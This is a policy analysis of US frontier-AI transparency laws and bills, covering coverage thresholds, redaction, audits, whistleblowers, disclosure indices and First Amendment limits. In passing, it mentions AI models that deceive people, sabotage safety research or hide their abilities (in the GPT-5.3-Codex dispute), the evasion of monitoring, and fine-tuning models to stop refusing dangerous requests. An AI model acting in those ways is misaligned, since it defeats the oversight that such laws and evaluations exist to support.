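The state laws and the FRONTIER Act all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A computing threshold is practical because a company can estimate its computing use before training begins, and so knows in advance whether the law will apply. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes, SB 53 requires it to consider whether companies can know this in advance and whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered.

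But as training methods improve, a company may be able to build an equally dangerous model with less computing. California's department will recommend updates each year from 2027, and the legislature can then raise or lower the threshold. Under H.R. 8094, the Federal Trade Commission could do the same by regulation. The FRONTIER Act lets its Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. If someone trained a model capable of serious cyberattacks with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The EU's AI Act sets its main computing threshold for the most powerful models at 10^25, a tenth of the American figure.

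The one-way rule protects small companies from a regulator who might gradually extend the law to them. But it fits badly with the bill's instruction to set thresholds that capture developers who pose catastrophic risk and to account for gains in efficiency, because those gains could be a reason to lower the thresholds.

Computing alone would treat a wealthy company and a struggling one alike, so the drafters added tests based on money. The states use revenue of $500 million in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act looks back over 36 months and combines revenue with spending on AI development:

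| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, registration, yearly compliance audit, internal-use summaries |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization |

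A company must pass both money tests to enter a higher tier, and the FRONTIER Act and the state laws sort some companies differently. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion and earned $100 million over three years is large under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws. An established software company with $2 billion in yearly revenue that spent $300 million training one frontier model would be large under the state laws but not under the FRONTIER Act. Spending is probably the better guide to the risk a company could create, since it more closely reflects the scale of the company's AI work. A developer with a lot of revenue from other products can more easily afford to comply.

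H.R. 8094 covers a company that offers a base model if the model exceeds 10^26 operations, 10 million monthly users or 10 million monthly downloads, or if it shows high performance at tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health, civil rights or certain other interests. The performance test could catch an efficient, dangerous model that falls below the computing threshold. But a company might not know that the law applied until it had tested the model, and could then dispute what "high" means.

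### Fine-tuned and open-weight models

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and posts its weights, and a startup then fine-tunes it with 10^22, or 1/30,000 as many. California and New York define a frontier developer partly by the computing that a person "has used, or intends to use", which seems to exclude the startup. The FRONTIER Act and the engrossed Illinois bill drop that phrase and count the original training run and later fine-tuning together, so a literal reader might conclude that the startup had trained a frontier model. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, and Congress could prevent it by restoring California's phrase.

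Because fine-tuners are exempt, a small team can take a downloadable model, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests and release it under a new name without having to produce a report. The team's version may be more dangerous than the original, and the original developer's report won't describe it.

H.R. 8094 is the only one of the six with a specific rule for companies that build on another company's model. If both companies are covered, the one building on the model must link to the base model's disclosure page and disclose any significant changes it makes. The rule also applies when the company uses the model through a paid connection. The link would also solve the problem of products that don't name their base model.

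The state laws and the FRONTIER Act make no exception for open-weight models. Both define deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a frontier developer that posts weights must publish the same report as one that sells access. The federal bill also calls for a new risk assessment when a model is substantially modified, and lists releasing its weights as an example. A company that first sold access to a model and posted its weights a year later would then have to publish a new report, which makes sense because it could no longer recall the model. The state laws leave more to the developer, whose framework must explain how it decides that a change is substantial.

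H.R. 8094 exempts "fully open-source" models but doesn't define the phrase. Ball's draft distinguishes an open-weight release, in which the developer posts only the model's parameters, from an open-source release that includes the code and training data. Without that distinction, a company that published weights but kept its training data secret could claim the exemption, even though the bill's download test seems meant for models of this kind.

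Exempting developers of models with public weights from publishing their pre-release test results would remove useful information about the models that are hardest to withdraw. The argument for an exemption is that anyone can test these models, and outside researchers can certainly learn more about them than about models they can only query. But few businesses or insurers could repeat a biology trial or a five-month cybersecurity exercise, so they still need to know what the developer found before release.

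### Companies that release nothing

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act require a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to others, unless it shares the model mainly for development or evaluation. A company that kept a frontier model to itself would never have to produce a transparency report on it, however capable the model was.

Safety frameworks and internal-use summaries partly fill this gap, but only large developers must produce them, and all four texts require revenue for a developer to count as large. A laboratory that had spent $4 billion of investors' money but had no product or revenue would not be large in California, New York or Illinois. It would also fail the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue test, despite spending four times the amount the Act requires. Unless it had affiliates with revenue, its main remaining duty would be to report serious incidents,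 so a state or federal office might not hear from it until after one had occurred.

Ball designed his spending test with such a company in mind. His example is Safe Superintelligence, which he describes as spending heavily on research while planning to release no public product until it reaches "superintelligence". Under his draft, a developer that spends $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months must publish a safety framework whether or not it sells anything. It doesn't have to publish a model specification until people use its product, because the specification describes how a chatbot should treat its users.

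Congress could get the same result by dropping the revenue condition from the FRONTIER Act's large tier. The condition presumably protects research companies that have no income yet, but a company that has spent $1 billion can afford to write down how it tests its models.

### Two sample developers

A hypothetical startup with 30 employees sells a legal drafting tool that 20,000 people use each month. It fine-tuned the downloadable model described above. It had $4 million in revenue last year and has spent $10 million on AI over three years.

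A hypothetical large laboratory trained its latest model with 5 × 10^26 operations and offers it to the public. It had $20 billion in revenue last year and $35 billion over the last three years, spent $40 billion on AI in those three years, and has 100 million monthly users in the United States.

| Text | Startup | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Almost certainly nothing | Framework, a report with risk summaries for each model, and internal-use summaries; ownership filings in New York and Illinois |
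| FRONTIER Act | Probably nothing, despite the loose wording on fine-tuning | Every duty in all three tiers |
| H.R. 8094 | Probably a link to the base model's page and an account of its own changes | Everything the Federal Trade Commission requires |
| Ball's draft | Nothing | Model specification and safety framework |

The tests in H.R. 8094 apply to the model, not to the company that offers it, and users of other companies' products count toward the model's total. The startup, with 20,000 customers, can therefore be a covered entity because the model in its product took more than 10^26 operations to train. If the base model qualified as fully open-source, the startup's duties would shrink further or disappear. California's AB 2013 could also apply to the startup, because it covers substantial modifications of generative AI systems and doesn't depend on a frontier threshold.

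If the startup made a reading tutor for children, it would have to meet all of the model specification requirements in Ball's draft. He sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users for general products but no minimum size for a language model "designed primarily for children", and he counts a company that fine-tunes a model as the developer of the resulting model. A firm with 200 young users would have to publish a comprehensive specification, archive every version, and describe its parental controls and its tests involving minors. This seems inconsistent with the draft's statement that its transparency measures apply only to the largest developers, though there may be good reasons to require it of anyone who builds chatbots for children.

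The laboratory would have to meet many disclosure requirements, but the required documents overlap. One safety framework could cover the ten matters that the states list, and one system card per model could contain both the identity list and the risk summaries. The additional work would come mostly from filings, separate schedules and differences in wording between governments.

### Whether disclosure burdens startups

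Perault argues that compliance falls hardest on small companies, and a fixed cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a report cost a hypothetical $500,000 to prepare, it would take 12.5 percent of the sample startup's yearly revenue and about 0.0025 percent of the laboratory's.

Under the frontier laws, though, the startup doesn't have to write the report. Representative Scott Franklin argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the FRONTIER Act leaves smaller innovators free to build by tying coverage to heavy spending. He is mostly right, because a company enters the large tier only after spending at least $1 billion in three years. Even if its framework, reports and audits cost $10 million over that time, they would add 1 percent to the smallest qualifying budget.

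The actual cost to a large developer may be lower, because much of the work is already under way. California's legislators found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, and Ball believes even his two documents together would not be onerous for well-funded companies. Both were arguing for a mandate, so neither had a reason to exaggerate the cost. Industry has objected to other parts of the federal proposal. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports pushback against the audit and data-sharing provisions of an earlier draft. A legislature could drop or soften those provisions and still require companies to publish their test results.

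The exemptions don't remove every burden from small companies. A young company that trains its own frontier model must still provide the identity list in all three states, whatever its revenue. Perault thinks a sheet of basic facts wouldn't burden a company of any size, so he is unlikely to object to the list, though he could object to the penalty. The FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million per violation per day applies to every frontier developer, whereas New York and the engrossed Illinois bill fine only large developers for failing to publish a document. Under the federal bill, a ten-person company that made an error in its language list would have good reason to hire a lawyer, even though the bill excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

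Ownership can also make a small company count as a large developer. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act add a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, so a startup that trains a frontier model after a large company buys it may immediately count as large. Ball goes further by treating 25 percent of the voting interests as control. A small AI developer could need a safety framework because one big investor holds a quarter of its votes and spends heavily on AI elsewhere. Counting affiliates together prevents a large company from avoiding the requirements by moving risky work into a small subsidiary, but a drafter who wants to spare independent startups should use a narrower definition of control.

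Fixed computing thresholds will cover smaller companies as computing becomes cheaper. New York's original bill guarded against this by also requiring more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version follows California and omits that test. In a few years a modest company might pass 10^26 operations while still far from the frontier. Under the state laws, it would still have to provide only the identity list, because their revenue test would exempt it from the risk disclosures.

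Startups also use disclosures. The legal drafting company has to choose a base model, and it can't afford to test several for deception, leaks or weak safeguards. If the large developers publish comparable results, the company gets free information that a bigger rival might pay a team to produce. Perault's cost argument leaves out this benefit. The benefit grows with the quality of the risk disclosures and is close to zero if developers publish only one-sentence summaries.

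The startup argument therefore supports generous size thresholds, clear rules for fine-tuners and light penalties for small companies, but not removing risk disclosures for large laboratories, which would have to make most of them. The thresholds rest on the assumption that dangerous models will remain expensive to build. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law.

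## Deciding what is published, what stays confidential, and how it is checked

After choosing the eight risk disclosures, a drafter must decide who receives each one. A developer can publish the information, file it confidentially with a government office, or open its records to an independent checker who publishes only the conclusions. A law can also split most of the disclosures into public and confidential parts. For example, the public might learn how often attackers beat a model's safeguards, while only the regulator sees the technique they used.

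### Three destinations

When a developer publishes its claims, critics it didn't choose can examine them. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, after comparing the company's published safety framework with what it published about a new model. If OpenAI had filed both in confidence, the group couldn't have compared them. Publication also informs people who can't demand the information privately, such as a small business choosing a base model. However, competitors and criminals can also read what is published, and a company that expects hostile readers may write as little as it can.

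A confidential filing suits information that is temporarily dangerous or commercially valuable, such as an unrepaired flaw or the abilities of an unreleased model. But outsiders can't tell whether officials read the filing or acted on it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the public can't use the state's records law to obtain incident reports or the summaries of risk from internal use. From January 2027, a state office must give legislators anonymized yearly incident totals. Those totals may have to be vague. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, so a reader could easily guess whose incident a detailed entry described.

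An independent checker can compare a published number with the developer's logs, which a critic or an official reading a summary cannot do. The public then has to trust the checker, whom the developer usually pays.

The table suggests a split for each disclosure.

| Risk disclosure | Public | Government, in confidence | Independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms and thresholds | All of it, so that critics can object to a threshold that is too high | Nothing further | Proof of when the developer set each threshold |
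| Capability results with safeguards off | Scores, methods and number of runs | Hazardous details, such as which pathogen a test concerned | Raw results, to confirm that the developer didn't leave out a worse one |
| Results with safeguards on and under attack | Time spent attacking, serious breaches found, and which ones the developer repaired | Working attacks that it hasn't repaired | Attack logs |
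| Deception and acting beyond instructions | Rates, and the situations tested | Cases that suggest a danger in a product people are using | Full transcripts and details of the monitoring, which could help someone evade it |
| Strongest attacker the weights should withstand | The claim, and who checked it | Thefts and serious weaknesses | The security measures themselves |
| Internal use of a more capable model | A short statement, perhaps after a delay | The model's permissions and monitoring, while staff are using it | Logs that show whether people reviewed its work |
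| Release decision | The decision, main accepted risk, reasons and approver | Any reason that depends on classified information | Internal memos, to see whether the published reasons were the real ones |
| Changes and serious incidents | Dated notes of changes, and an account of each incident once it is safe to give one | A prompt report | Incident records |

Internal use is the hardest item to classify as public or confidential. A public statement that staff are using a much stronger model could reveal to rivals what the company will sell next and might encourage them to hurry. But regulators need the information most while the model is only used internally, because no customer or outside researcher can examine it yet. ARI would keep its proposed quarterly filings on automated research confidential, but would require public summaries of the part about safety, testing and human oversight,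 which it considers less commercially sensitive. A law could also let the developer delay the public statement until it releases the model or six months have passed, whichever comes first.

### What a developer may black out

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both let developers redact what they publish, but on different terms. The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Rule | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
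|---|---|---|
| Permitted reasons | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with another law | The same, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" |
| Strictness | The redaction must be necessary | The same kind of test applies to licensed verifiers' reports, but the clause on the developer's own reports has none |
| Explanation | The developer describes what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows | The developer describes what it removed and why |
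| Full copy | The developer keeps it for five years | The developer keeps it for five years and sends a copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Challenge | No special procedure | For verifiers' reports, federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask for a review within 30 days |

The federal bill's biggest improvement is that it gives the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. A company is less likely to redact an embarrassing result as a "trade secret" if an official will read it anyway. The bill is inconsistent about compliance audits, though. One clause has the developer send the government a redacted audit report, while the general rule on redactions calls for an unredacted copy. Congress should specify which version the government receives.

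The phrase "risk-prevention mechanisms" is also worryingly broad. Safeguards prevent risk, so a developer might claim that it can redact everything about how its safeguards performed. Without a necessity test for the developer's own reports, an official would have little basis for objecting. Neither text gives researchers a right to request a review.

The EU relies more on confidential filing, so a developer can give officials sensitive details without first preparing a public version. But an outside expert who would have spotted a badly designed test may never see it. An American law could adopt confidential filing and still require a public report.

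Companies were already worrying about trade secrets before SB 53 took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). Some of those secrets belong to other firms. A developer may have promised a data supplier or testing company that it will keep certain facts private. In a law-review post, Martinez points out that the developer could then breach its contract by redacting too little, or break the disclosure law by redacting too much. She suggests that the parties re-examine their agreements. A statute could help by setting a minimum that no redaction may touch:

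> A developer may redact details of its test methods, but not the fact that it ran a test, the result, or which safeguards were active.

In rare cases, the result itself might be dangerous to publish. The law could then allow the developer to withhold it if the regulator agrees in writing, and require the public report to mention that agreement.

### Whether a document exists, is complete and is true

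People often say that a company "complied" with a disclosure law without saying what they checked. Suppose a developer's system card claims that outside attackers spent 40 hours testing a model's safeguards and found no serious breach. Anyone can confirm online that the company posted the card by the release date. A reader who has the list of required fields can check whether the card is complete, such as whether it names the attackers and the version they tested. To find out whether the claim is true, someone has to see the attackers' logs or talk to the attackers.

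A vague law makes it hard to judge whether a disclosure is complete. Unlike SB 53's call for "summaries", the detailed wording suggested earlier would let an outsider find a missing field without special access.

Truth needs other tools. Legislators have mainly used liability for false statements, audits, licensed verifiers and protection for whistleblowers.

### False statements and penalties

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a developer makes them, so it could cover a blog post as well as an official report. The U.S. House bill covers only statements in the transparency report that the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading, but it applies to every subject in that report, including the languages the model supports. Both texts excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

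Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty under SB 53, which is capped at $1 million per violation. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier, with $20 billion in yearly revenue, earns that in under half an hour. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would violate the Act but face no fine under it.

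Under the FRONTIER Act's daily fines, a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. State attorneys general who opt in could also sue, which matters if the federal government has no interest in enforcing the law. But heavy daily fines for minor mistakes give lawyers a reason to remove informative sentences. ARI would penalize knowing falsehoods and missing records, protect developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith, and never punish a company just for making a truthful disclosure. This gives companies a reason to admit bad test results, although the results may still have other consequences under the safety rules.

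### Audits and licensed verifiers

Liability for lying deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the lie. ARI's main criticism of SB 53, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, is that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to let any evaluator check their claims.

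ARI also complains that SB 53 sets no standard for the promises themselves. A developer could publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk. ARI writes that a developer could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version, though the law requires it to justify a material change. ARI reads the statute correctly in both criticisms, but the earlier one is more serious for a disclosure law because readers can spot a weak promise but not a false test result.

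New York later mostly kept California's approach, while Illinois added yearly audits. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their safety frameworks. The auditor and the developer could not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would get access to records, staff and systems, though the developer could require the work to take place on its premises and could restrict note-taking. It would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

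An audit of this kind checks only whether a developer follows its own framework. If the framework promises one easy biology test before each release, the developer passes by running it. ARI's blueprint separates compliance, meaning whether a company does what it promised, from adequacy, meaning whether the promise is good enough. The FRONTIER Act assigns adequacy to independent verification organizations, private bodies that the Under Secretary would license. Each very large developer would have to hire one to report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

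The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and would have to describe any limits on its access. This would clearly improve on the arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post before anyone outside saw it. The developer could still redact the public version.

There are three reasons to doubt that the verifiers would work as intended:

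- **The developer chooses and pays the verifier.** A strict verifier could lose customers. ARI would send fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer, and rotate verifiers.
- **Hardly any suitable verifiers exist.** The duty to hire one would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier with room for a client, and the bill has no fallback date if that never happens. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president warned that the market would take years to set up while the July bill displaced state laws immediately. The sponsors' November revision, which would let more protective state laws survive, makes that gap less dangerous.
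- **Verifiers would have broad immunity.** If a catastrophe happened, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Immunity may persuade firms to enter a market where one mistake could bankrupt them. But it also weakens their incentive to be careful, and ARI would withdraw it once the public depended on private verifiers instead of government examiners.

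ARI would start with government examiners and bring in private verifiers only after officials had certified that enough good ones existed. Checking could then begin before a market for private verifiers develops, but a government team needs money and rare skills. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has an appropriation of $15 million a year, and an earlier draft would have authorized $100 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* about that draft. On the current budget, examiners could probably check a few important claims well, but not everything that every large developer publishes.

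There is also disagreement about which developers should be audited. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports audits for all frontier developers, not only large ones, according to AP. A middle option would be to check smaller companies at random. If a developer knew that an examiner might ask for the logs behind any number it reported, it would have a reason to get every number right.

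### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that a company's report is false long before an auditor does. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

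These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a false safety claim could rely on California's general whistleblower law, because the claim breaks SB 53. If she noticed something dangerous but legal, she might have no protection. LawAI explains that employees need to be able to report dangers as well as crimes, because new AI risks often don't involve a clear legal violation. A drafter could close the gap by protecting any worker, including a contractor, who reasonably believes that a model poses such a danger.

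Federal drafters, by contrast, dropped the section against retaliation that appeared in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. ARI objected that the FRONTIER Act, the July bill, gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Restoring the section would burden a law-abiding company very little, and it would help most with claims that outsiders cannot test.

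### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework violates SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) presents both sides.

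OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in the model. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card released with the model.

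The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI had acknowledged that it has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

The disagreement was about what OpenAI had promised, and the complaint didn't depend on a missing document or a false number. OpenAI's staff may always have intended its reading, but readers first learned of the clarification when the model came out. A company that can settle the meaning of a threshold in the same document that reports the test has almost as much freedom as one that sets the threshold afterwards. An auditor could have looked for earlier internal records showing how staff understood the rule. The standard could also require developers to publish any clarification of their frameworks before relying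 on it.

When Nolan wrote on 10 February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The public had an accusation and a denial, but no official finding. SB 53 sets no deadline for responding to a complaint and doesn't require officials to explain why they dropped one, so silence could mean that they were investigating, had cleared the company or had never looked. The state's first yearly summaries, due from January 2027, will cover incidents and whistleblower reports, but the Act doesn't require them to mention complaints like this one.

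### How much developers disclose in practice

The most detailed measurement of company disclosure covers 2025, before SB 53 applied. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a specific fact that a company either adequately discloses or doesn't. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, gathered the information themselves for six that didn't, and let companies respond. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

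The average had been 58 in 2024, but the 17-point drop is an imprecise measure of how much disclosure changed. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added new companies, including xAI. The new companies don't explain the whole drop, because six companies that were in both editions also scored lower, by an average of 15.5 points. Their drops ranged from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, but the new indicators affected their scores too. The index is therefore better evidence that disclosure was low in 2025 than that it had collapsed.

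A high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe. About a third of the indicators concern what went into a model, such as data, labour and energy, most of which a risk assessor doesn't need. The findings on testing are more relevant here. Companies tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to understand or repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

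Developers have published some safety documents late and others not at all. In spring 2025, Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. If a law requires the report by the release date, it is easy to prove that a report was late. Whether a developer may skip the report depends on how the law defines a frontier model, and outsiders may not know how much computing power went into training.

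Scores for safety practices are also low. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, published grades for nine companies. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts graded the companies in six categories, including risk assessment and safety frameworks, using public information and what the companies provided. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got an A in any category. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method doesn't suit a company that releases open models.

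The evaluators also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Readers can check this by comparing two versions of a company's framework, whereas letter grades depend heavily on the graders' values. The finding supports ARI's complaint that companies can revise their own promises.

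Disclosure after release is also weak. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores nine model providers on what they reveal once people are using a model, and they average 44.4 percent of the possible points. OpenAI scores highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. Companies that run other developers' models for customers often don't fully disclose changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. A customer could be using a model that behaves slightly differently from the one in the developer's report.

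Transparency scores depend on the questions asked. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark that scores models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU's AI Act, Meta's small Llama 3.2 models get 31 of 42 points, or 74 percent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta scored 31 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index. Both scores can be right because they cover different models and facts. A legislator who hears that a company is "74 percent transparent" should ask which models and facts the score covers.

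Even specialists struggle to compare companies that define their own measures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about whether people can monitor their models' written reasoning. All three disclose results, but Anthropic defines some of the concepts differently. The audit is limited because two of its authors assigned the scores, using a scale that defines only the lowest and highest marks. The paper recommends repeating the audit with evaluators inside the companies or with an independent verification organization. All these scorers relied mainly on public documents or on companies' own answers, so they could judge what developers disclosed much better than whether it was true.

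### Signs of an empty report

An assessor may learn almost nothing from a report even if it contains every required heading. The wording in the table is invented, but readers can look for the same patterns in real system cards.

| Warning sign | How it shows in the text | What a useful report gives |
|---|---|---|
| Praise instead of a result | "Extensive testing" or "robust safeguards", with no figure nearby | The score and the number of runs |
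| Reassurance without a search | "We found no evidence of dangerous behaviour", with nothing about who looked | The testers' time, access and methods |
| Procedure instead of an outcome | A page about the safety committee, and no account of what it decided | The decision, the reasons and the approver |
| An unclear subject | "Our latest models", where a version name should be | The exact version, and whether its safeguards were on |
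| A convenient comparison | A score set only against the company's own older models | Results from people or another developer's model on the same test |
| A rule that arrives with the result | "We interpret our framework to mean", in the report on the model that needs that interpretation | A dated rule from before the test |
| A borrowed reputation | The name of a respected outside tester, without its findings | What the tester concluded, and whether it was free to publish |
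| A blanket redaction | "Withheld for security reasons" across a whole section | The result, with only the hazardous details removed |
| Recycled text | The last model's paragraphs under a new model's name | A note of which tests the developer repeated |

Ordinary comparison software will find recycled text in seconds. It will also find sentences that a developer has deleted since the previous report without saying so. These deletions may be more informative than anything the developer added.

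One of these signs alone proves little, because a developer may reasonably write only two sentences about a risk that its model is far from posing. Several signs in the section on the model's most dangerous ability give a regulator good reason to ask for the logs. A dishonest developer could avoid all these signs by inventing specific numbers, so examiners should sometimes ask for the logs even when a report looks excellent.

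## Keeping required disclosures within the First Amendment

A court could strike down even well-chosen requirements to disclose risks. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies as well as people. It binds both Congress and the states, so a federal law that replaced state laws would still have to comply with it.

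Perault's constitutional objection to making companies speculate about future risks is based on this limit, and requiring a short list of plain facts would be legally safer. But courts have also let states require companies to publish measurements they would rather withhold, and most of the eight risk disclosures are closer to measurements than to speculation.

### Three levels of review

A court first decides how closely to examine a disclosure law, and that choice often settles the case.

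| Test | When a court uses it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The law compels commercial speech that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The requirement has a reasonable link to a legitimate purpose and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | The law regulates other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
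| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates the content of non-commercial speech | The interest is compelling, and no less restrictive law would serve it |

Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. In close cases, they also consider whether the statement is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A system card fits these criteria badly because, although it describes a product, it isn't an advertisement, and a developer has little commercial reason to publish a test in which its model attacked outsiders.

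The first test takes its name from an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court let the state require that disclosure, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate information about his own terms.

The Court narrowed that test in 2018, in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

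Even a short list of factual disclosures may be unlawful. In the same case, the Court rejected a second notice, which required unlicensed centres to tell clients, truthfully, that they had no medical licence. California had shown only a hypothetical harm and required the notice in advertisements in as many as 13 languages. However, the Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

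### Child-safety assessments and content-moderation reports

Opponents of broad AI disclosure rely on two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

The first concerned a California law on children's privacy. Before offering an online service that children were likely to use, a business had to write an impact assessment addressing eight questions, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content. It then had to plan how to reduce each risk, and give the assessment to the state's Attorney General on request. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued.

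In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit held that requiring companies to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material was likely unconstitutional in every application. A company can't estimate that risk without first deciding what is harmful. For example, if a company shows more material about eating disorders to a student who is researching them for school, it has to form an opinion on whether that material is bad for her. The court treated such opinions as non-commercial speech on a controversial subject. It added that the duty to reduce the risk made companies act as censors for the state.

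Under strict scrutiny, California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary filters, educating parents, and enforcing existing criminal laws. The confidentiality of the assessments did not help California either. The assessment requirement was still blocked when the Ninth Circuit returned to the case on other issues.

The Ninth Circuit objected to the risk assessment required by California's Age-Appropriate Design Code because the risk in question was exposure to disfavoured speech. It wrote that making businesses measure and report certain other risks from their services "might not create a problem". It contrasted the assessment with a privacy rule that makes large companies report how many people asked them to delete or correct personal data, which it called purely factual. In *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, Goldman (2024),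 a law professor who welcomed the decision, expects it to help invalidate laws that require risk assessments, including those for AI, but that reading is too broad.

The second law, AB 587, applied to social media companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue. Twice a year, each company had to tell the Attorney General whether and how its terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. Legislators later added drug distribution to the list. The company also had to describe its policies on each category and report how many posts it had flagged, removed or restricted. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

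California's AB 587 required social media platforms to report whether and how they defined categories such as racism. The state defended this as a transparency measure, since a company with no definition could just say so. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit asked "transparency into what?" It reasoned that a platform's terms may be commercial speech, but its views on what counts as racism are political, even when it has already written them into a policy. If a disclosure were commercial just because customers found it useful, a state could require a company to disclose its managers' political affiliations. The court applied strict scrutiny, and California didn't argue that the requirement could survive it.

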